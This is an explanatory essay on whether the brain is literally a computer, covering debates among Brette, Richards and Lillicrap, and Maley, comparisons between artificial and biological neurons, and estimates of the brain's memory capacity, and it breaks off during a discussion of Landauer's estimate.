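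Turing also showed how to write a machine's list of rules on the tape as a string of symbols. One fixed machine, called a universal machine, can then read the list, followed by the input, and do whatever the listed machine would have done. The user gives it a new job by changing what is on the tape rather than the machine, which is roughly what people do when they install software. Universality concerns only which functions a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory, so a laptop is universal in the same sense, even though some calculations would take it longer than the age of the universe or need more memory than anyone could build.

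Richards and Lillicrap admit that on the formal definition alone, nearly every object would count as a computer. A thermostat computes a function whose output is "on" below the set temperature and "off" above it. A thrown ball traces a parabola, which is also computable, so someone could throw one to find points on the curve. The brain almost certainly computes functions in this weak sense as well. The main exception would be a brain that solved problems no Turing machine can solve, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed, but nobody has convincingly shown a brain doing that. Since the claim is equally true of thermostats, we learn little about brains from it.

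Brette thinks that people who say the brain runs algorithms are making a stronger claim and need to argue for it. An algorithm consists of elementary operations applied in a certain order. Planets follow laws, but nobody has found a list of operations that they carry out. The same is true of the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine at a steady speed by using spinning weights to open and close a valve. Neuroscientists often say that the brain computes the location of a sound. If they mean only that people can tell where a sound comes from, Brette argues, the word "computes" adds nothing, and if they mean that the brain locates the sound through a series of small operations, they have to identify those operations.

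### The brain as a literal computer

Richards and Lillicrap conclude that computer scientists use "computer" to mean physical machinery that could, in theory, compute any computable function. Computer scientists use the word literally for DNA and quantum computers, but they don't apply it to a thrown ball. Richards and Lillicrap give two main reasons for thinking that a brain qualifies. The first is that a person with a pencil and paper can follow any program, given enough time. The second is that artificial neural networks can implement any computable function, and real circuits of neurons can presumably do at least as much.

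The brain is literally a computer on that definition, but not on the everyday one, a manufactured device that works through its input step by step. Richards and Lillicrap therefore think the dispute is over two meanings of a word, and they would rather ask what kind of computer the brain is. They think this question has already been productive. For example, ideas from data compression have helped researchers understand how the brain represents images, and dynamic programming, a technique for planning ahead, has helped explain why the brain replays memories.

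Brette argues that something is not a computer just because it could in theory be made to compute any function. Somebody could in theory wire a large enough pile of transistors into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer because it has no way to take in instructions and turn them into behaviour. He makes the same objection to the argument from neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network can implement any logical function if somebody chooses the right connections, but nothing in the brain corresponds to the person choosing them.

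The pile is a good answer to the argument from neural networks but not to the one from pencil and paper. A person who has been sorting a list can switch to long division when instructed, without being rewired. In 2022 Brette accepted that an educated person might trivially be a computer in this sense, since engineers modelled computers on people doing sums, but he now denies that even a person can be one. However, cats and small children cannot follow written programs, and educated adults' ability to do so is no evidence that they see or walk by following one. So Richards and Lillicrap's definition fits an adult with a pencil better than it fits a brain.

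### Why Brette says no

Brette makes his fullest case in his book, *The Brain, In Theory* (2026). *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience news site, published the part about computers as *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*. The excerpt starts from the premise that to be a computer is to be programmable. A system is programmable if a user can change some of its elements, which act as the program, at will to make the system behave in a chosen way. This definition includes electronic, analog and quantum computers but excludes the pile of transistors.

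Brette's next premise is that nobody programs a brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the mind programs it, and he could call the brain a computer literally because he believed the mind was separate from it. Few neuroscientists now believe this, and they more often say that evolution programmed the brain. Brette answers that the genome specifies proteins and constrains development but contains no map of the brain, let alone a list of synaptic weights. He adds that programming requires a goal, whereas evolution selects among random changes, so anyone who says literally that evolution programmed the brain is describing intelligent design.

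Programmers sometimes produce software through random changes and selection, and the result is still a program, so a program doesn't need an author who planned it. But such a program works only because the computer was built to accept any program, and Brette can fairly ask what in a brain corresponds to that computer.

The remaining candidate for the brain's programmer is the brain itself, which changes its own connections as it learns. Brette replies that these changes follow particular biological rules and that the brain cannot choose them. A cat cannot program itself to play chess, though an outsider who could rewire its brain might be able to make it play.

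Brette's last premise concerns those connections. In a model of a neural network, the activity of the neurons changes according to fixed laws while the model runs. The synaptic weights stay fixed during the run, and the modeller can set them to any value beforehand, so they serve as the program. A Chinese review of the book by Wang Xie, *大脑是不是一台计算机？* (2026), compares the weights to a lamp's brightness dial, which the owner turns, and the neurons' activity to the temperature of the bulb, which heats up on its own. Brette argues that a living brain has no such dial, because its synaptic weights change all the time under the brain's own laws, just as the neurons' activity does, and that the line between settings and states exists only in the model.

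One possible answer is that a slowly changing quantity can serve as a setting for a fast process. A synaptic weight that takes an hour to change noticeably is practically constant during the half-second it takes to recognise a face. This preserves the division between setting and process for some synapses and some tasks, but other synapses change within a fraction of a second. The answer also does not identify a user who could set the weights at will, and Brette's conclusion depends more on the lack of such a user than on how fast the weights change.

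During training, a fixed rule adjusts the weights of an artificial network, and no engineer picks the individual values. This resembles learning in a brain, but engineers can also stop the training, copy the weights to another machine or overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Wang objects that Brette is arguing against the computer of 1958, with its program, its user and its numbered memory, and that these features are disappearing from machines. The objection holds for how people understand the most capable AI systems, since nobody can fully explain their answers, but the hardware is as programmable as ever.

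From these premises Brette concludes that neither the brain nor a person can literally be a computer. He points out that most philosophers who defend a computational view of the mind ask whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. He also cites David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, who agreed that the brain is a computer in a sense but thought that "to say this without qualification is misleading". Marr preferred to call it an information-processing device.

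### Computing without a program

Whether the brain computes is a separate question, and Brette is sceptical about that as well. In an interview for the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), he goes back to the people with pen and paper whose work Turing and Church were trying to define. Writing down an intermediate result is useful only if it stays the same until somebody changes it. Early engineers had trouble building computers because electrical signals fluctuate, so they needed circuits that settle into one of two stable states, and a clock to prevent circuits from being read before they settle. Quantum computers are hard to build partly because their elements do not stay stable for long. Some philosophers hold that whether a thing computes depends on how one looks at it. Brette objects that, if this were so, Turing and von Neumann would not have needed to design a computer,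 because they could have looked at a rock in the right way.

He argues that neurons never settle like this. Their voltages fluctuate constantly, and they affect each other continuously, not just at each tick of a clock. The psychologist Randy Gallistel accepts much of this description but concludes that the brain must have stable symbols somewhere, perhaps in a molecule, because animals that keep track of their position on a journey must store and update numbers. Brette replies that stable patterns can arise in a system whose parts keep changing. Half the proteins in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced in about a week, yet the cells keep their shape.

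He also finds time missing from computation. A digital clock contains a counter that could just as well count cells under a microscope, and only the part that ticks makes it a clock. A weather simulation gives the same forecast whether it runs in an hour or a week, though after a week the forecast may be useless. Thermostats and brains have to act at the right moment. Engineers deal with this by giving programs deadlines, and a computer that controls a car's brakes is still a computer. So a list of the functions that brains compute would be an incomplete description of them, but the need for timing does not show that brains do not compute.

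The philosopher Corey Maley rejects the assumption that computing requires a program. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he observes that we can use the theory of computation to work out what a given computer can do, but not which physical objects are computers, just as we cannot use number theory to work out how to count clouds. He bases his own test on devices that people have used. The human computers of the last century worked with slide rules as well as written digits. A slide rule computes even though it has no program and cannot compute every function.

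By Maley's test, a computer must contain representations, meaning physical states that stand for something else. It must also have a mechanism that responds only to the property that does the representing and changes only that property. A digital computer stores the number 86 as a row of high and low voltages that spell 1010110, and an analog one might store it as 86 volts. In both cases, a circuit computes by changing the voltages, whereas warming the hardware with a hair dryer doesn't count because temperature doesn't represent the number. Lifts and light switches are not computers because the states they go through represent nothing.

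Maley gives the example of the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by sound. The louder the bat's call, the faster a nerve from the moth's ear fires. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it closes its wings or flies erratically. The firing rate represents how close the bat is, and the moth's neurons act on it. Maley concludes that the moth's nervous system literally computes, probably in analog form. He adds that the claim could turn out to be false if researchers found that brains do not use representations or do not handle them in the right way.

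A mechanical thermostat is a hard case for this view. Its metal strip bends as the room's temperature changes, and the switch responds only to the bend. If the moth computes, the thermostat seems to compute too. Maley could say that the bend merely causes the switch to close and does not stand for anything, but a critic could say the same about the moth's nerve. Maley acknowledges that neuroscientists use "representation" loosely. His test moves the dispute from what counts as a computer to what counts as a representation, which is at least a question about what neurons do.

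### How the book was received

Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* came out in April 2026 to serious reviews and modest sales. In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín called it "intense and intricate" and praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks" and for refusing to treat theory as a mere accessory to experiment. According to Wang, the philosopher Tim Crane wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that Brette argues forcefully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer, and the neuroscientist György Buzsáki has called Brette the Wittgenstein of today's neuroscience. Paul Middlebrooks, who interviewed Brette for Brain Inspired, said it was the closest thing to the book he would want to write himself, but he also suggested to Brette that treating spikes as separate from the rest of the cell has been a useful approximation.

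Wang's main objection is that Brette offers no workable alternative to the computer metaphor. Brette proposes seeing the brain as a self-organising community of living cells. But Wang argues that to study such a community, scientists have to take it apart and build a model with variables they can control, which makes it look like a machine again. The danger lies in treating the brain only as a machine. This objection does not make any of Brette's premises false, but it helps explain why most neuroscientists can find his argument interesting without changing how they work.

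Engineers have a different reason for not worrying. When Brette criticized the idea of neural codes in 2019, a DeepMind group that included Lillicrap replied that AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, had succeeded without any theory of neural coding. That is a fair defence of AlphaGo, but it doesn't answer Brette's criticism, which was about brains.

Researchers have not settled the matter since. In November 2026 the same podcast featured Nima Dehghani's formal account of how computation can arise in physical systems (*What makes computation possible in brains?*, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether to use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

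### The argument from history

Many critics of the metaphor argue that people were wrong to take the brain for a system of pipes, a telegraph and a telephone exchange, and that the computer, the latest machine in the series, will turn out to be wrong too. Simon, who defends the computational view, states the worry fairly when he asks whether that view will one day seem as quaint as the hydraulic one does now.

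The older machine comparisons failed as accounts of the whole brain, but parts of some of them survived, such as the mathematics of signals in wires that Hodgkin and Huxley adapted. Their failure is also weak evidence that the computer comparison is wrong. Astronomers proposed many wrong theories about the paths of the planets before Kepler proposed ellipses, and those errors were no evidence against his theory. Past failures are a reason for caution when supporters accept a new theory on the same grounds as the old ones, and the popularity of a machine is certainly a poor ground.

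The historical argument works best against the claim that the brain resembles a desktop computer, since that claim, like the older comparisons, likens the brain to one particular device. But that claim already fails on other evidence. The history of these comparisons has no bearing on whether a computer can simulate a brain, because a computer can simulate something without resembling it, as it does with pipes and telephone exchanges.

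It has little bearing on computable functions either, because Turing based his definition on human calculation, before electronic computers existed. The precedents should worry people who claim that the brain is literally a computer and have a laptop in mind. They are less of a problem for Maley's definition, because it also covers the abacus and the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek gears for astronomical calculations.

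These definitions are so broad, however, that they are hard to test. Swammerdam could refute the hydraulic theory by showing that a muscle does not swell, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show that a brain could not, even in theory and with unlimited time, compute every computable function. The computer metaphor may have outlasted the others partly because some versions of it predict so little. Cobb, in an extract on the Genetic Literacy Project's website, expects that every metaphor eventually limits understanding more than it helps, but says there is no agreement about whether the computer metaphor has reached that point.

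### What follows for comparisons in FLOP/s

Even if the brain is a computer, we cannot infer its speed from that. Universality does not depend on speed, so a cheap chip and a supercomputer are equally universal. Richards and Lillicrap's argument rests partly on the example of a person computing with pencil and paper. Such a person might multiply two long numbers in a minute, which is about 0.02 FLOP/s. This is the only figure that comes directly from treating a person as a computer, but nobody would accept it as a measure of the brain's speed.

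Maley's analog brain has no natural rate in FLOP/s either. The number of arithmetic steps needed to simulate the moth's nerve digitally depends on how precisely the simulation must follow the firing rate and how often it updates. Similarly, the number of operations needed to simulate the weather depends on how much detail forecasters want. If they halve the length, width and height of their boxes and also halve the time step, they need sixteen times as many operations to simulate the same air. Any conversion rate between spikes and FLOPs likewise depends on a decision about which details of the brain to keep.

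For the same reason, Brette's arguments do not refute estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's question of how much would be enough makes sense whether or not the brain is a computer. Landgrebe and Smith challenge such estimates more directly, because they deny that any amount would be enough.

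## Calling computers brains: artificial neurons and real ones

Engineers call computers brains about as readily as neuroscientists call brains computers. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) point out that most metaphors work in only one direction. "Love is a journey" describes love, but "a journey is love" means something else. With brains and computers, people switch direction without noticing. They say they can't process something or lack the bandwidth for it, and also that a laptop is sleeping or won't talk to the projector.

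Neuroscientists usually compare the brain to a computer to develop theories, while technologists usually compare the computer to a brain to explain their products to non-experts. The second comparison is as old as computers. Edmund Berkeley titled his popular 1949 book about them *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*.

Baria and Cross argue that comparing brains to computers gives the mind less complexity than it deserves and the computer more wisdom. Someone who hears that a machine has neurons, learns and remembers will expect it to learn and remember as people do. But computer memory returns exactly what a program stored, and a network's "learning" is often an adjustment of weights that stops before anyone uses the product. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worried that the comparison also makes people seem simpler than they are. He complained in 1985 that writers on computer-assisted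 teaching had reduced education to building up conditioned reflexes, which he thought an inadequate description even of a dog.

The evidence that such words change behaviour is indirect. Baria and Cross cite experiments in which people's attitudes to crime shifted depending on whether a text called it a virus or a beast. They also describe the first COVID-19 vaccinations at Stanford's medical centre, where administrators got doses before front-line staff and blamed an "algorithm". The algorithm was a simple formula written by a few people, but protesters chanted against it. Baria and Cross suspect that a plainer word would have directed the anger at the administrators. That is plausible, but nobody ran the comparison.

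They also reply to people who say that the brain is literally a computer. A gun is literally a hole-puncher, they write, but an institution that campaigned on that statement should reconsider if people began to perforate documents with rifles. This objection concerns careless communication and does not challenge the definition.

### What an artificial neuron leaves out

Like an artificial unit with its weighted sum, a cortical neuron combines inputs of different strengths, and the comparison starts from that resemblance.

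The first difference is timing. The artificial unit receives its inputs as a set of numbers and always gives the same output for the same numbers. A neuron receives spikes at particular moments, and the effect of each spike on its voltage fades over tens of milliseconds. Spikes that arrive together may therefore make it fire when the same spikes spread over a second would not. Stone notes that the artificial unit keeps no trace of its recent inputs. Many networks take earlier inputs into account, but only as a whole, not in the single unit.

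The effect of a neuron's inputs also depends on where they arrive. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes how synapses interact along the dendrites. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, which let in much more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen each other's effect. The voltage in the cell body also depends on whether the synapses on a branch become active in sequence from the tip towards the cell body or in the reverse order. In an artificial neuron's weighted sum, reordering the inputs along with their weights doesn't change the result.

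An artificial neuron passes on a number, whereas a real neuron sends a spike that releases chemicals. Brains use dozens of neurotransmitters and have several hundred types of neuron, with different shapes and ion channels. Most artificial networks use one or two kinds of neuron and have nothing that corresponds to the chemistry.

Training an artificial network usually changes only the weights of connections that its designer laid out. A cortical neuron also makes and loses connections as it learns. Beniaguev estimates that it connects to about 10,000 of the roughly 100,000 axons within its reach. Only about one in ten of its excitatory synapses, which push it towards firing, substantially affects the cell body, and the others may serve as a reserve.

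An artificial neuron can be a good component even though it is simpler than a real one. Engineers want units that take little compute and are easy to train, and they can make up for each unit's simplicity by using a great many of them.

### Copying one neuron with a network

One way to measure the gap between artificial and real neurons is to find how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (*Neuron*, 2021), using a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. The model calculates the voltage throughout the cell by solving thousands of equations.

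They fed random spikes into the model's synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its response. They then trained artificial networks to predict from the same spikes, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be.

The researchers first tried the method on the simplest standard model of a neuron, called integrate-and-fire, which adds up its inputs, lets their effect fade and fires at a threshold. One artificial unit was enough to copy it. The unit needed 8,000 weights to cover the last 80 milliseconds of input at each of 100 synapses, but the weights followed a simple pattern, shrinking smoothly for older inputs. Timing alone therefore doesn't make a neuron much more complex than an artificial unit.

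The detailed model was much harder to copy. The first network to succeed had seven layers of 128 channels each, or nearly 900 units if each channel counts as one, and it used the last 153 milliseconds of input. The researchers scored networks by how reliably they ranked moments with a spike above moments without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They trained 75 networks of different sizes to copy this cell, and those that met their standard of 0.991 had five to eight layers. They trained another 62 to copy the same cell without its NMDA receptors, and a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the extra depth therefore comes from those receptors and their positions on the branching dendrites.

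The researchers call the size of their network an upper bound because their search may have missed a smaller one. They tried only two kinds of network, and a different standard would have changed the exact number of layers, though not the trend. They also copied a simulation rather than a real cell, so the result lacks anything the simulation leaves out. However, the seven-layer network still worked on clustered and synchronised spikes after training on random ones.

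They conclude that networks of cortical neurons are deeper and more powerful than their wiring suggests. The experiment shows that one weighted sum cannot reproduce what this cell does, but it does not show that the brain uses everything the cell does. The drips from a leaky tap are also hard to predict, though the tap is not a sophisticated device. A machine that did the neuron's job might not need to reproduce its exact firing times. Whether it would need to affects how many FLOP/s it takes to match a neuron.

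### A chip and a bee

In August 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a postage-stamp-sized chip with a million artificial neurons. PBS reported that it was about as complex as a bee's brain, and Slate's *How Much Can Your Brain Actually Process?* quotes the same comparison from *The New York Times*.

The neuron count is about right. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a worker honeybee about 810,000 neurons. Stone's figure of 100,000 fits a fruit fly better. But a male honeybee (drone) has about 1.15 million and a cockroach 1.2 million, so the chip is as close to either of them as to a worker. Workers find the flowers and bring home the food despite having fewer neurons than drones, so neuron count is evidently a poor guide to ability even within one species.

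Slate objects that the comparison implies that IBM's neurons are about as complex as a bee's. TrueNorth's neurons fire when their charge reaches a set value, as Scientific American's *Brain-inspired computing reaches a new milestone* explains, so they resemble the model neuron that Beniaguev's team could copy with one unit. The team found a rat's neuron harder to copy. A bee's neuron may be simpler than a rat's, but that doesn't mean it is as simple as the chip's. TrueNorth also has 256 synapses per neuron, because each of its 4,096 cores connects 256 input lines to 256 neurons. That number comes from the chip's design and isn't based on insect brains.

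Only the most powerful computers of 2017 came close to a bee's brain by Lemire's count of transistors, but a 70-milliwatt chip had already come close in 2014 by the count of neurons.

Modha (2014), who led the IBM project, was more careful than the newspapers. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, he wrote that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here", and listed the ability to learn while running as something his team hoped to add. But he also used labels that invite comparison with brains. He called an earlier single core "worm-scale" and a supercomputer simulation with 100 trillion very simple synapses "human-scale", though the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time.

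### A worm with 302 neurons

Copying a brain takes more than knowing how many neurons it has and how they connect. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram is forty years old, but it still lacks a full simulation. The neurobiologist Paul Roossin told Slate that the worm does "some quite amazing learning and behavior", while an artificial network of 302 units can hardly do anything. He exaggerates, since a network of about that size can learn to read handwritten digits. But such a network does one job, while the worm has to find food, avoid danger and mate.

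Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, tested what the worm's wiring contributes on its own. The method turns the wiring diagram into a network of simple artificial units with fixed connections, and training adjusts only a small final stage that reads the network's output. If evolution had put much of the worm's ability into the pattern of connections, the real diagram should beat a shuffled one of the same size, but the shuffled versions often did better. The diagram is not a ready-made program, though it may still matter for what worms actually do, since the tasks were standard benchmarks rather than a worm's own problems and the results varied a good deal with the set-up.

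Convincing behaviour can also mislead. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a team at the University of Washington connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fruit fly body. The worm's network received signals from the fly's senses, and the team trained a second, artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can hardly encode how to walk, and the team calls the result biologically meaningless.

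In September 2026, after researchers released a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, people posted videos of "fly brains" that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, traded cryptocurrency or drove robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

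### Parameters and synapses

Writers often compare language models with brains by dividing the brain's number of synapses by the model's number of parameters. Stone writes that the brain has about 300 times as many connections as "ChatGPT-4". His figure of 600 trillion synapses implies that the model has two trillion parameters, a number that OpenAI did not publish when it released GPT-4. With the lower estimate of 100 trillion synapses, the ratio falls to 50.

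The ratio also assumes that a parameter and a synapse are the same kind of thing. If nine in ten synapses throughout the brain are as weak as Beniaguev's figure for cortical neurons suggests, counting only the strong ones reduces 300 to 30, or 50 to 5. Other considerations push the ratio up, since a synapse whose effect depends on timing and on its neighbours may take more than one number to describe, and the brain has also learned which axons to connect to. The comparison also depends on how many bits a synapse can hold.

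The single-neuron study widens the gap less than it may seem to, even though each neuron needs a network of several layers. Beniaguev, Segev and London point out that the inner weights of that network describe how the cell works and stay mostly fixed, while learning takes place mainly in the input layer, where the synapses are. A model that used such a network for every neuron would need much more computation, but it could share the inner weights among neurons of the same type, so the number of values it has to learn would grow much less.

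Stone himself doubts that size explains ability. The ratio also compares a text model with an organ that keeps a body breathing and upright, so having 600 trillion parameters would not by itself give a model human abilities, and a smaller model might have them. Parameter counts are useful for comparing similar models trained in similar ways, but not for comparing a model with a brain.

### Networks that predict brain activity

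The best argument for calling these networks brain-like is how their units respond, not their size. Around 2013 Daniel Yamins and his colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects, but not on brain data, contained units that responded to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects.

Researchers test how closely an artificial network resembles a brain by showing the same pictures to an animal and to the network. For each recorded neuron, they fit a weighted combination of the network's units to the neuron's activity, then test it on pictures not used in the fitting. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that the combination explains. The best networks explain about half. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, report that people have praised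 artificial networks as the best current models of how the brain processes information.

The approach has spread to language. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes how researchers adjust large language models to match recordings of people's brains during natural tasks, so that neuroscientists can use the models somewhat as they use laboratory animals. In vision, MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* reports a study in which animals and a network learned to identify the same objects, and the network reorganised in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the animals' brains.

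These results are hard to dismiss as a play on words, because a shared name alone would not predict a neuron's response to a new picture. The cause of the resemblance is less clear. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well vision models and language models predicted activity in the visual cortex of people and macaques who saw the same thousand pictures. Models trained only on text did about as well for the monkeys as for the people. Monkeys have no language, so the match cannot mean that the visual cortex is organised around language. The likelier explanation is that text, pictures and brains all reflect regularities of the same world. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* supports this explanation. It found that, among 162 vision models, those whose features most often appeared in other models also predicted monkey neurons best.

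A network can also develop similar features through a different learning process. Most training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the output to find how each weight should change. Stone says researchers generally consider it an implausible way for brains to learn. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for signs of it in the human brain, but neither the order nor the location of the signals matched what backpropagation should produce.

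### Testing the match in reverse

If a network works like a visual cortex, its units should predict the activity of the cortex's neurons, and the neurons should predict the activity of its units. Until recently, researchers mostly tested the first direction. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested the second in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026. The main result in their preprint, *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), is that networks that explained about half of the variation in monkeys' neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict.

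The 1,320 pictures showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, faces and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 were drawings, outlines and other unusual versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and object recognition tests with 80 people. The same lopsided result appeared in several quite different network designs.

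The 288 sites are a tiny sample of the region, so a unit that they fail to predict might still match neurons that nobody recorded. Muzellec and Kar had a good control for this. When they used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the prediction worked equally well in both directions, although those recordings were just as sparse. The control does not fully rule out a sampling problem, because a network layer can have many more independent features than a sample of neurons, and the abstract lists the number of features among the things that affect the score.

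Kar says that today's systems solve visual tasks "partly using internal strategies that the brain may not use". The measurements show that the networks contain features the brain may not use, but not that the networks depend on them. The units that the monkeys' neurons predicted were better than the unmatched units at predicting which objects people and monkeys would confuse, so the unmatched units seem to contribute less to the human-like part of the behaviour. They may still help the network get the right answer by other means.

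The usual ways of improving a network can widen the gap. A summary of a talk by Muzellec in *1B2A April 2026 Issue 2* (2026) reports that greater capacity and better performance on a single task raised the score in the usual direction but lowered it in reverse, while training on several meaningful tasks improved the balance. This counts against the expectation that networks will become more like brains simply by becoming larger and better.

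However, this mismatch can change with training. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same imbalance in a vision model and then changed its training so that its activity varied along fewer independent dimensions. Monkey neurons could then explain 29 per cent of the variation in the model's units, up from 12 per cent, while the share of the neurons' variation that the model could explain fell modestly. Part of the gain may arise because there is less to predict in a model with fewer independent features. The researchers tested only one network design and measured only one of its layers.

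Even a good score in both directions would leave several explanations open, because very different networks can fit the same recordings about equally well. Kriegeskorte Lab's *Making Models Disagree to Learn How Brains Compute* (2026) describes searching for pictures on which the competing models make different predictions, then showing those pictures to an animal or a person to see which model is right.

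## Counting the brain's memory in bits

Estimates of how much the brain can remember vary far more than counts of its neurons. Slate found published figures for long-term memory ranging from 100 megabytes to 10 exabytes, a hundred-billion-fold difference.

The usual calculation multiplies 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each and by one byte per synapse, which gives 10¹⁵ bytes, or one petabyte. The neuron count is close enough. The synapse count is at the top of the published range, and the bottom would give 100 terabytes. The figure of one byte per synapse is harder to defend, because a byte can take 256 values and nobody has shown that a synapse has 256 different strengths.

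*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a raw capacity of 1,000 to 10,000 megabytes for 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ neurons, or a little under one bit per neuron. *Evolution of the human brain* cites 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, which is only as precise as the 10¹³ bits it was converted from.

Much of the disagreement arises because "memory" can mean the number of states that brain tissue could take, the amount a person can be shown to remember, or the amount of information that flows through the nervous system. These quantities can differ, just as a hard disk's capacity can differ from the total size of the files its owner can open and from the amount of data that has ever passed through its cable.

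### The states a synapse can take

The number of bits something can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that can be told apart. Two states give one bit, eight give three, and 26 give about 4.7. The strength of a synapse varies continuously, so the number of usable strengths depends on how precisely the brain can set them.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure this precision in the rat hippocampus. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and looked for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same neuron, so if experience sets their strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecise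 the process is.

Such images don't show synaptic strength directly, so the team used the volume of the spine head, the small knob on the dendrite that receives the signal. Earlier work had linked larger heads to stronger synapses. In 17 pairs from three rats, the two volumes were nearly identical. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3 per cent of the average, while the largest spine heads were 60 times the size of the smallest.

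The team then worked out how many sizes fit into that sixtyfold range if an ideal observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Each size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one before, and 1.17 multiplied by itself 26 times is about 60, so there are 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. If the pairs had differed by twice as much, the same formula would have given 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits, so the small sample matters less than it might seem.

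Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later sorted spine heads into non-overlapping size bins and calculated the information from how synapses were spread among them. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. The higher figure is what 24 equally common sizes would give.

Publicity for this work has made the change sound larger than it is. Researchers had previously assumed one or two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is between two and five times as much. Neuroscience News quoted Bartol as saying that there are 10 times more discrete synapse sizes than people had thought, but ten times as many sizes adds only 3.3 bits. The Salk Institute (2024) credited the later analysis with "accounting for 10 times more information storage".

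The figure also varies within the hippocampus. Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only 10 sizes, or about 3 bits, in a different layer, and only after stimulation that lastingly strengthens synapses.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the human brain's storage capacity by assigning 5 bits to each of its 10¹⁴ synapses. The total is 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round to 50. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain.

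The total is too low in one respect, because it ignores which axons each neuron connects to. Beniaguev estimates that a cortical neuron connects to 10,000 of the 100,000 axons within its reach. If it could connect to any 10,000 of them, the pattern of connections could store about 47,000 bits. That is another 4.7 bits per synapse, which would double the total.

Such totals describe what an outside observer could read from a complete map of the brain. But a network of neurons has to retrieve its memories through spikes, as *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out. A synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, so a single spike can't reveal its strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes before its average response indicates its strength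 as precisely as its size does. At one spike a second, that takes about 22 minutes.

Many memories also share the same synapses, and each new one can disturb the others. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) therefore calculated both how many patterns a network can hold as stable states and how many bits it stores per synapse, a calculation nobody can yet do for a real brain.

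The highest recent estimate is based on patterns of neural activity rather than synapse sizes. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons and found that they settle into long, repeating patterns that depend on how the activity started. Ma and Guo treat each possible pattern as a stored item and estimate a maximum of 7.48 exabytes for the human brain. That is 87 megabytes per neuron, almost as much as the lowest published estimate for the whole brain.

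Ma and Guo's theory allows infinitely many patterns unless one limits how finely time is divided. They compare their model with binary devices at the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, whereas a precise fibre in the optic nerve times its signals to about a thousandth of a second. The brain cannot use patterns as separate memories if its neurons cannot detect the difference between them. Ma and Guo have counted the patterns their equations allow, but have not shown that a brain could set, keep and read that many.

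### What people can be shown to remember

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory without examining brain tissue. According to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), he treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured the information that went in and came out.

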